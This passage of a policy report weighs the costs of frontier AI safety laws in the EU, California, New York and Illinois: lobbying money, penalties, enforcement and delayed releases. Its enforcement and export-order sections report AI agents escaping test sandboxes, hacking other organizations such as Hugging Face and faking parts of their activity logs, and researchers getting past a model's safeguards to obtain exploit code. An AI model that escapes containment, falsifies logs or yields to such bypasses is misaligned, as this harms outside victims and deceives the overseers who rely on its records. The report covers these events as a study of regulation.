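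Google and Mistral signed the Code despite their complaints. Google warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, citing copyright, slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. Mistral's chief executive had joined other European business leaders that July in asking for a two-year pause in the Act, only weeks before Mistral signed. Neither company found the Code so costly that it preferred to show the Commission by other means that it complied with the Act.

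xAI supported the safety chapter but called other parts of the rules harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. This is surprising if safety was the expensive part, since xAI had more safety work left to do than the other large American developers. However, signing costs nothing by itself, and xAI's framework did not cover all four of the Code's mandatory risks until June 2026.

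Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, attributed the refusal to legal uncertainty and to measures that he said went far beyond the Act. Meta still had to comply with the Act. It may have expected its own methods of complying to cost less, or it may have wanted to avoid commitments that regulators could later interpret strictly. Kaplan's explanation fits the second reason better but doesn't rule out the first.

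### Campaign spending and the price of compliance

Opponents of state AI laws also spent on elections. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors.

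The network chose Bores as its first target. In its first advertisement against him, it warned of burdensome regulations that would eliminate jobs in the state, Quartz reported. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and spent heavily to support him. Anthropic is a significant backer of Public First, although it barred an associated nonprofit from using its donations for elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Bores lost the June 2026 primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

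The table compares these sums with AEI's highest estimate for RAISE paperwork, which is 2,810 hours for one company in the first year, or $282,714 at the lawyers' rate used earlier. Donation totals come from Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) and Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), and the rest from Stan.

| Political money | Amount | Multiple of $282,714 |
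|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's spending against Bores | Over $8.1 million | 29 |
| Public First's spending for Bores | About $15 million | 53 |
| All AI super PAC spending on the 2026 congressional elections | $79 million | 279 |
| Leading the Future's funds raised by February 2026 | Over $125 million | 442 |
| Donations from AI developers and key individuals to industry-affiliated groups | Over $180 million | 637 |

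The amounts overlap, so they can't be added together. Even the smallest would have paid for ten companies' paperwork for almost three years. But the hours used in that comparison cover only paperwork. The spending doesn't look out of proportion to the earlier hypothetical total of $100 million a year for ten developers.

The donors also wanted far more than relief from one law. A national override could have removed state rules on many other uses of AI, and investors such as Andreessen and Horowitz own stakes in companies that those rules affect. Public First's money is another reason not to treat campaign spending as a measure of compliance costs, since the $15 million spent on Bores's behalf would then imply that safety laws save developers money.

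### Why oppose a cheap law?

The timing of the campaign against Bores suggests that its backers feared future laws. Hochul had signed RAISE six months before the primary, and defeating Bores, its sponsor, could not repeal it. But a defeat could keep him from writing a federal law and discourage other politicians from proposing similar laws.

A campaign like this can make financial sense even if the existing law costs nothing. Suppose a stricter law would cost the industry $5 billion, and a $125 million campaign reduces its chance of passing by five percentage points. The campaign would then save the industry an expected $250 million. The industry also had reason to fear stricter laws, since Illinois added audits in 2026 and Congress was considering government approval of new models by December.

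Liability explains the objections to SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE better than paperwork does. SB 53 kept the safety frameworks and incident reports but dropped the duty of care and the ban on unreasonable risk. After Newsom signed it, Meta called it a positive step and OpenAI welcomed it as a path toward harmonization with federal rules. Companies risk little by praising a law that has already passed, but neither company had been as friendly to SB 1047.

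There is also some evidence of a present cost. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers that had signed the EU Code as compliant with California's rules. A company has little reason to ask for this unless it expects duplicate work. The request is consistent with a modest cost, though, because the duplicate work would be filings and assessments that OpenAI had already agreed to make in Europe.

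None of the objections to SB 1047 or RAISE described here included an estimate of what a developer would have to spend. This omission is more informative than the lack of a figure in Anthropic's prospectus, because a company fighting a bill would gain from publishing a large estimate that it could defend, whereas a company selling shares has good reasons to avoid giving one.

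## Enforcement, penalties and incident reports

Opponents of the early bills objected mainly to liability, and the state laws that passed carry much smaller penalties. No fine under those laws or the EU's rules for general-purpose models had become public by early December 2026. Developers faced investigations and lawsuits that year, but most of those in the United States relied on older laws.

### Maximum penalties and what triggers them

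California sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Accounts that give $10 million probably rely on an earlier version of the bill. A California Legislature analysis lists the cut from $10 million to $1 million among the amendments, and the Legislature's final analysis confirms the lower figure.

New York can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, under *Section 1427* (New York State Senate, 2026). Morrison Foerster notes that the March 2026 amendments cut these limits from $10 million and $30 million. Illinois also has limits of $1 million and $3 million, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Another firm, Clark Hill, mentions further Illinois penalties of $1,000 per day and the recovery of unpaid fees.

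Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and only from large frontier developers. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their laws. California's law does not expressly rule them out, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out.

The EU's maximum fine grows with the size of the company. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines for negligent breaches as well as intentional ones.

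| Law | Maximum penalty | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | A missing or inadequate document, a banned statement, an unreported incident, or a breach of the developer's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same four |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same four, or failing to obtain an audit |
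| EU AI Act | 3 percent of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A breach of the duties for general-purpose models, a false or incomplete answer to the Commission, refusing access to a model, or ignoring an order |

### Expected penalties

A company deciding how much to spend on compliance has to consider how likely a fine is as well as how large it could be:

expected penalty = chance of being caught and fined × size of the fine

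A hypothetical developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue faces a maximum penalty of $1 million (0.01 percent of revenue) for one violation in California and a maximum of $300 million (3 percent) in the EU. If the developer estimates a 5 percent chance of paying the maximum, its expected penalty is $50,000 in California and $15 million in the EU.

Suppose this developer could save $2 million by skipping tests that its framework promises. It would still save money after paying a single California fine, even if the state were certain to catch it. In the EU, even a 1 percent chance of the maximum fine would make skipping the tests unprofitable. Actual fines in either place could be far below the maximum.

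California's penalty clause doesn't specify how to count violations. If skipping the tests for four releases counted as four violations, the developer could owe up to $4 million in California. New York and Illinois could each add $10 million once their framework duties apply. The total of $24 million would be 8 percent of the EU maximum.

Losing access to the European market could cost more than a fine. If the developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, it would lose about $38 million in sales each week its models were unavailable there. After eight weeks, the lost sales would exceed the maximum fine.

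The chance of being caught is much harder to estimate. California has no routine inspections. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the EU AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. They have to supervise developers whose own safety teams may be larger.

### The complaint about an OpenAI coding model

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within days of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Chief executive Sam Altman had said it was the company's first model to reach the "High" risk level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

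OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on substitute tests. It was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) gives the objection some support because it describes a model that can take on long-running tasks. But it also describes users steering the model as it works, so it doesn't show how well the model works alone.

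A court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised in a document that OpenAI wrote. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty had become public by December. Even a successful case over this one release might bring a fine of no more than $1 million.

### Investigations under older laws

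In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organizations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

Several state attorneys general responded in August with the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), warning OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, according to the Alabama Attorney General (2026).

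California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that he was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta called OpenAI a "public nuisance" and its safety claims deceptive, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

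Public nuisance and deception are legal grounds that long predate SB 53, and they don't depend on its definition of an incident or its $1 million cap. To the extent that the case rests on them, OpenAI would have faced it without SB 53, so its legal fees are not an incremental cost of the law. SB 53 could still affect such cases, because prosecutors can use the safety documents it requires as more statements to compare with what a company did.

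The same reasoning applies to other actions against OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) lists a nonprofit's lawsuit against OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and demands for documents that the Federal Trade Commission reportedly sent to both companies in October. OpenAI says the lawsuit is completely without merit.

### Incident reports in California

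SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report an attack that prompted investigations in several states. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the attack did not cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

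SB 53 requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them, even if nobody is hurt, and Mission Local cites METR's finding that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. The state would also have had to find that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

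The legislature narrowed the list of reportable incidents before it passed SB 53, limiting some categories to events that cause harm. Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would have required reports of some failures of control even if no one was injured, which supports his view.

The number of incident reports California has received is not public. Developers file them through a confidential channel, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must send the legislature its first annual summary, with only anonymized, combined information, by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Members of the public can also report incidents. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that the law's transparency measures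 don't go far enough.

The list of reportable incidents is so narrow that developers could file no reports and still be complying with the law. A total of zero would suggest that the reporting duty had cost them little beyond setting up a procedure.

### Whistleblower cases

No retaliation lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026, though an employee may have complained privately, either internally or to the attorney general. Mission Local reported that an Anthropic researcher had publicly quit over safety concerns, which is not in itself a retaliation claim.

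The legislature also removed contractors from the bill's protections, so an outside tester on a temporary contract may have less protection than an employee doing the same work.

### The EU's requests and planned investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. In the requests, the AI Office assumed that companies had already prepared their documents and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. It asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their additional duties. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

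Answering a regulator's questions costs a company money even if no fine follows. If 20 people each spent ten working days on a reply, at the $2,000 a day assumed earlier, the cost would be $400,000. A company with complete records could spend far less.

On October 14, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered subjects including security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the security questions include whether developers run models in environments the models can't escape. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the same day that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's attacks. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

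Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not concluded that either company broke the AI Act.

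### Does the AI Act cover internal testing?

The Act's research exemption may give the two companies a strong defense, because their models attacked other organizations during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to this activity, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report. He considered it a stretch to say that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes a test.

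An unnamed Commission official agreed that the EU would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers there. People familiar with the planned investigations instead told Bloomberg, Stanciuc's source, that the companies may have failed to assess risks properly during internal research.

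Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply even to models a company never releases. This matters because OpenAI found that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face.

Scannell's reading fits the wording of the exemption better. The Commission would have a stronger case if a model involved was already on sale in Europe, because the duty to assess a marketed model covers risks from its development. If the Commission's broader reading prevails, developers may have to secure experimental models to the Act's standard, including ones that never earn revenue. This could cost them much more than answering questions about models already on the market.

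### What a year without fines shows

SB 53 had been in force for 11 months by December 2026, and the Commission had held its enforcement powers for four. Investigations of complicated technical failures can take longer than that.

A lack of fines would also be unsurprising if some developers had broken the rules. If they committed five violations, each with an independent 10 percent chance of leading to a fine within the year, the chance of no fines would be 0.9^5, or about 59 percent.

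Critics argue that the laws lack verification. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs California's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The public learned the details of the OpenAI attack from the company and from outside investigators it chose to let in. According to Mission Local, those investigators could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. KQED points out that other developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them.

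OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. In the blogger Goryachev's summary, OpenAI argues that public safety should not depend on a company discovering its own failures.

Others think disclosure can deter bad behavior without many fines. Wiener still considers SB 53 strong. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how disclosure can work as a deterrent. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's framework with what the company published at release, without needing a subpoena or an audit. OpenAI had to defend its decision publicly within days, and losing customers' trust could cost a company of its size far more than a $1 million fine.

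That kind of pressure works only on what outsiders can see. California keeps incident reports and summaries of internal risks confidential, and the summer's attacks happened during testing, when developers publish the least. Publicity can also lead a company to change its promises instead of its safeguards, as OpenAI may have done with its separate SB 53 framework. The case for verification is therefore stronger for internal testing than for public releases. Illinois's audits will provide some of that verification starting in 2028.

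## Whether regulation delayed or blocked model releases

A late release can cost a developer far more than a fine under the state laws. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would have raised that by 5 percent, each day of delay would cost about $9 million in sales, nine times California's maximum penalty for one violation. Outsiders can see delays more easily than compliance spending because release dates are public, but finding out what caused a delay is much harder.

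### Late releases in the EU and the UK

The broadest evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to their US launches, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

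The researchers then used public sources to judge the main cause of each of 68 delays and non-releases. They tentatively attributed 56 to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Data protection law was the main legal obstacle, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Images, audio and live video faced more obstacles than text. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, named the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as the primary cause, according to *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026).

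Researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any release. British figures support this finding. The AI Act does not apply in the UK, which has data protection law much like the EU's, yet companies delayed or withheld models there about two-thirds as often as in the EU. If some companies treated Europe as a single launch region, however, an EU rule could also have delayed a British release.

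The 11 percent figure counts late releases without measuring how late they were, so it can't be converted into lost sales. Even a long delay may affect only part of a business. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the EU as a web app 71 days after the US, at a time when it was the highest-ranked model on Epoch AI's capabilities index. But European companies could build it into their own products from the first day through Anthropic's API. Anthropic lost some European subscriptions because of the delay, but probably little revenue from business customers.

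### The laws that companies blamed

Several of the best-known cases involve features built on a model rather than the model itself. The table lists the main cases from 2023 to 2026. It draws on *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025), published by CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, and *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026).

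| Product | What happened in the EU | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard and Gemini, from 2023 | Both arrived late | EU regulation in general |
| Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | Arrived 18 months after the US launch | EU regulation in general |
| Google's AI Overviews, May 2024 | Arrived nine months after the US launch, and in only eight countries by April 2025 | Privacy law, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act, which big US companies cite together |
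| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Arrived in spring 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's Llama 4, April 2025 | Withheld at launch | EU regulation in general |
| Apple's Siri AI, June 2026 | Withheld on iPhones and iPads, with no date given | Digital Markets Act |

The Digital Markets Act, a competition law, requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals equal access. In June 2024, Apple held back Apple Intelligence and two other features, blaming the act because it feared that having to open them to competitors would put users' privacy at risk (DW). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) considered the link between that concern and the delay unclear.

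Apple gave a similar reason for Siri AI two years later. It wanted to phase in its own solution over 18 months, and objected that the Commission would otherwise make it give any virtual assistant direct access to user data. A Commission spokesman replied that Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption and that nothing in the act stopped it from launching new products. Either way, the dispute is about competition and would exist even if Europe had no AI safety rules.

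The timing suggests that the AI Act didn't cause Meta to withhold Llama 4 from Europe, though Meta's strong criticism of the Act makes that explanation look plausible. Meta withheld the model four months before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Models already on the market by August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply, so the Act gave Meta a reason to launch in Europe sooner.

OpenAI's voice feature for ChatGPT, Advanced Voice Mode, is harder to classify. Taylor Wessing reports that OpenAI launched it in the UK in early October 2024 but left out EU countries. The UK and the EU have similar privacy laws, so OpenAI may have expected stricter enforcement in the EU or worried about a different EU law.

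There is also some reason to doubt companies' explanations. CEPA reports that many European policymakers think American companies delay launches to discredit the rules. Doing so would sacrifice revenue in a market of 448 million people, though less for a feature that earns little by itself. The European consumer group BEUC argues that Europeans lose nothing when a company holds back a product it can't make lawful. Jackson adds that legal pressure has sometimes changed a product instead of blocking it. For example, after Ireland's data protection regulator took X to court, the company agreed to stop training its Grok model on EU users' public posts.

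### Before and after August 2025

The GovAI researchers found that delays generally became rarer over the years. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. If the AI Act's model duties were a major cause of delay, delays should have become more common after August 2, 2025, when those duties began to apply to new models.

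The most capable models reached the EU and UK with little delay. Claude 3 Opus, in 2024, is the only model that reached the EU late while it ranked first on Epoch AI's index. No top-ranked model reached the UK late.

However, five months is a short period. The dataset averages about four releases a month, or roughly 20 between January and May 2026. If each had an 11 percent chance of a delay, the chance of seeing none would be 0.89^20, or about 10 percent. The true number of releases was probably higher, since companies now update their models more often, and zero delays would then be less likely to be due to chance. But one company's decision often covers several related models, so 20 releases may represent far fewer independent cases.

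A larger decline in delays could also have hidden a small increase caused by the AI Act. The researchers suggest that delays fell because regulators had clarified how privacy law applies to language models and because the companies had built up their compliance departments. The data also end in May 2026, three months before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules.

The biggest limitation is that a gap between US and EU release dates can show only delays that affect Europe alone. The Code of Practice requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on sale in the EU. A developer that wants a single worldwide launch may hold the model back everywhere until it finishes that assessment. The law would then have delayed the release in every country, but the gap would still be zero. Only the company's internal schedule could show how long the model had been ready.

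The figures also exclude models that companies offer only to selected customers. The researchers mention GPT 5.5 Cyber, GPT Rosalind and Claude Mythos, all released in 2026 to approved organizations. Many American companies, like many European ones, could not use these models.

### How SB 53 could delay a release

A delay caused by California's SB 53 would be even harder to find by comparing release dates across countries, because the law applies to a developer's US launch. The law itself gives developers little reason to wait, since it has no approval step and no minimum testing period.

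A developer's own framework is more likely to cause a delay, if it promises tests or safeguards that are not ready in time. If OpenAI had agreed with The Midas Project's reading of its framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, SB 53 would have delayed the model until the disputed safeguards were built. OpenAI read the framework differently and released the model on its own schedule.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

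The US government used export-control law, not an AI safety law, to take two frontier models off the market in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using either model without a license. The ban included foreign nationals in the United States, among them Anthropic employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

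The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

On June 26, the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, after three days on sale and 18 days offline.

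### The legal basis and the objections

The department acted through an "is-informed letter", a notice to one company that it needs a license for exports that would not otherwise require one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes such letters as used fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. No earlier letter had been used to cut off every foreign national worldwide.

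Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a license for items that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

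Mayer Brown raises doubts about both the item and the activity that the department tried to control. Earlier rules had applied to a model's weights or source code, and this would be the first time the department treated the model itself as controlled technology. The letter also treated remote use as an export, although the department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern about foreign intelligence services. But that concern does not obviously justify a ban on users in Canada or Britain. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

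Anthropic's main objection was that other models posed the same danger. When it repeated the tests in the Amazon report, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. It also argued that nobody can yet make a model immune to such tricks, so applying the same standard industry-wide would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It also reported that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

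The company did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted the law to set out a process with clear technical grounds. It also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

Others questioned the administration's motive for the order. It had been in conflict with Anthropic since February over military use of the company's models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from an extreme view of national security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had provoked the order by advertising how dangerous its model was. Just Security pointed out that the same department had promised in 2025 to rescind an earlier export rule on AI because it would burden American companies.

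### What Anthropic had to change

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But it blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This makes the product slightly worse for customers, a loss that compliance budgets would not include.

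Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with technical staff and computing power for testing them. It promised to report serious new ways around its safeguards and to set up teams for joint research. Some of these commitments continued work it had been doing with the government for nearly two years.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). No statute required this approval. In a similar case that month, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (DW).

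Before the order, Anthropic had voluntarily taken on other burdens, which are part of its alignment tax and not effects of the order. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, and acknowledged that this had real drawbacks for its relationships with customers.

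### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might suffer "material revenue losses" from two government actions earlier in 2026: the president's order that federal agencies stop using its models, and the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. It also warned that actions like the June export order could happen again and seriously damage its reputation (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)). The article contains no figure for sales lost while the models were offline.

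The quarterly results don't isolate the loss either. Rijo reports revenue of $11.555 billion in the second quarter, when nearly all of the shutdown took place, and growth of 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz considers that growth disappointing by Anthropic's standards, but blames stronger rivals, the data retention rule and possibly the time of year.

Anthropic earned about $127 million a day in the second quarter, or $2.3 billion over 18 days. If Fable would have brought in a tenth of that, and three-quarters of those sales went to Anthropic's older models instead, the loss would be about $57 million. Both fractions are invented, so this is only a rough guide to the possible loss. The $57 million is nearly 40 times the roughly $1.5 million that The Future Society forecast for making a large model comply with a strict draft of the AI Act.

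Investors had reason to worry about Anthropic's plans to go public as well as 18 days of lost sales. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public before May 21, 2027 from about 88 percent to 78 percent. Its median date moved only five days earlier, from December 20 to December 15, 2026. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so any damage to its plans was brief.

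### Why the order is not a cost of the safety laws

The order did not rely on the AI Act, SB 53 or any other frontier safety law. The Commerce Department could have sent the same letter if none of those laws had existed. The loss is therefore the same with or without the laws, and it cancels out of the incremental cost formula. It might not have canceled out if a report required by a safety law had prompted the order, but the information came from Amazon's researchers.

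The case helps estimate what a future law could cost if it let the government block models, as the main bills before Congress in December 2026 would. The ban on unreasonably risky releases that California and New York dropped could also have kept a model off the market. The paperwork required by the laws that passed costs developers very little compared with the losses from a blocked model.

But the June order was unusually disruptive. It took effect immediately, after customers had started using the model, and because of how the department worded it, a restriction on foreigners also shut the model down for Americans. A review before launch would disrupt fewer customers, and a law could give a company time to fix a fault before it had to withdraw anything.

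The order interrupted Europeans' access to a leading model more abruptly than any EU rule had. The GovAI researchers think American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.
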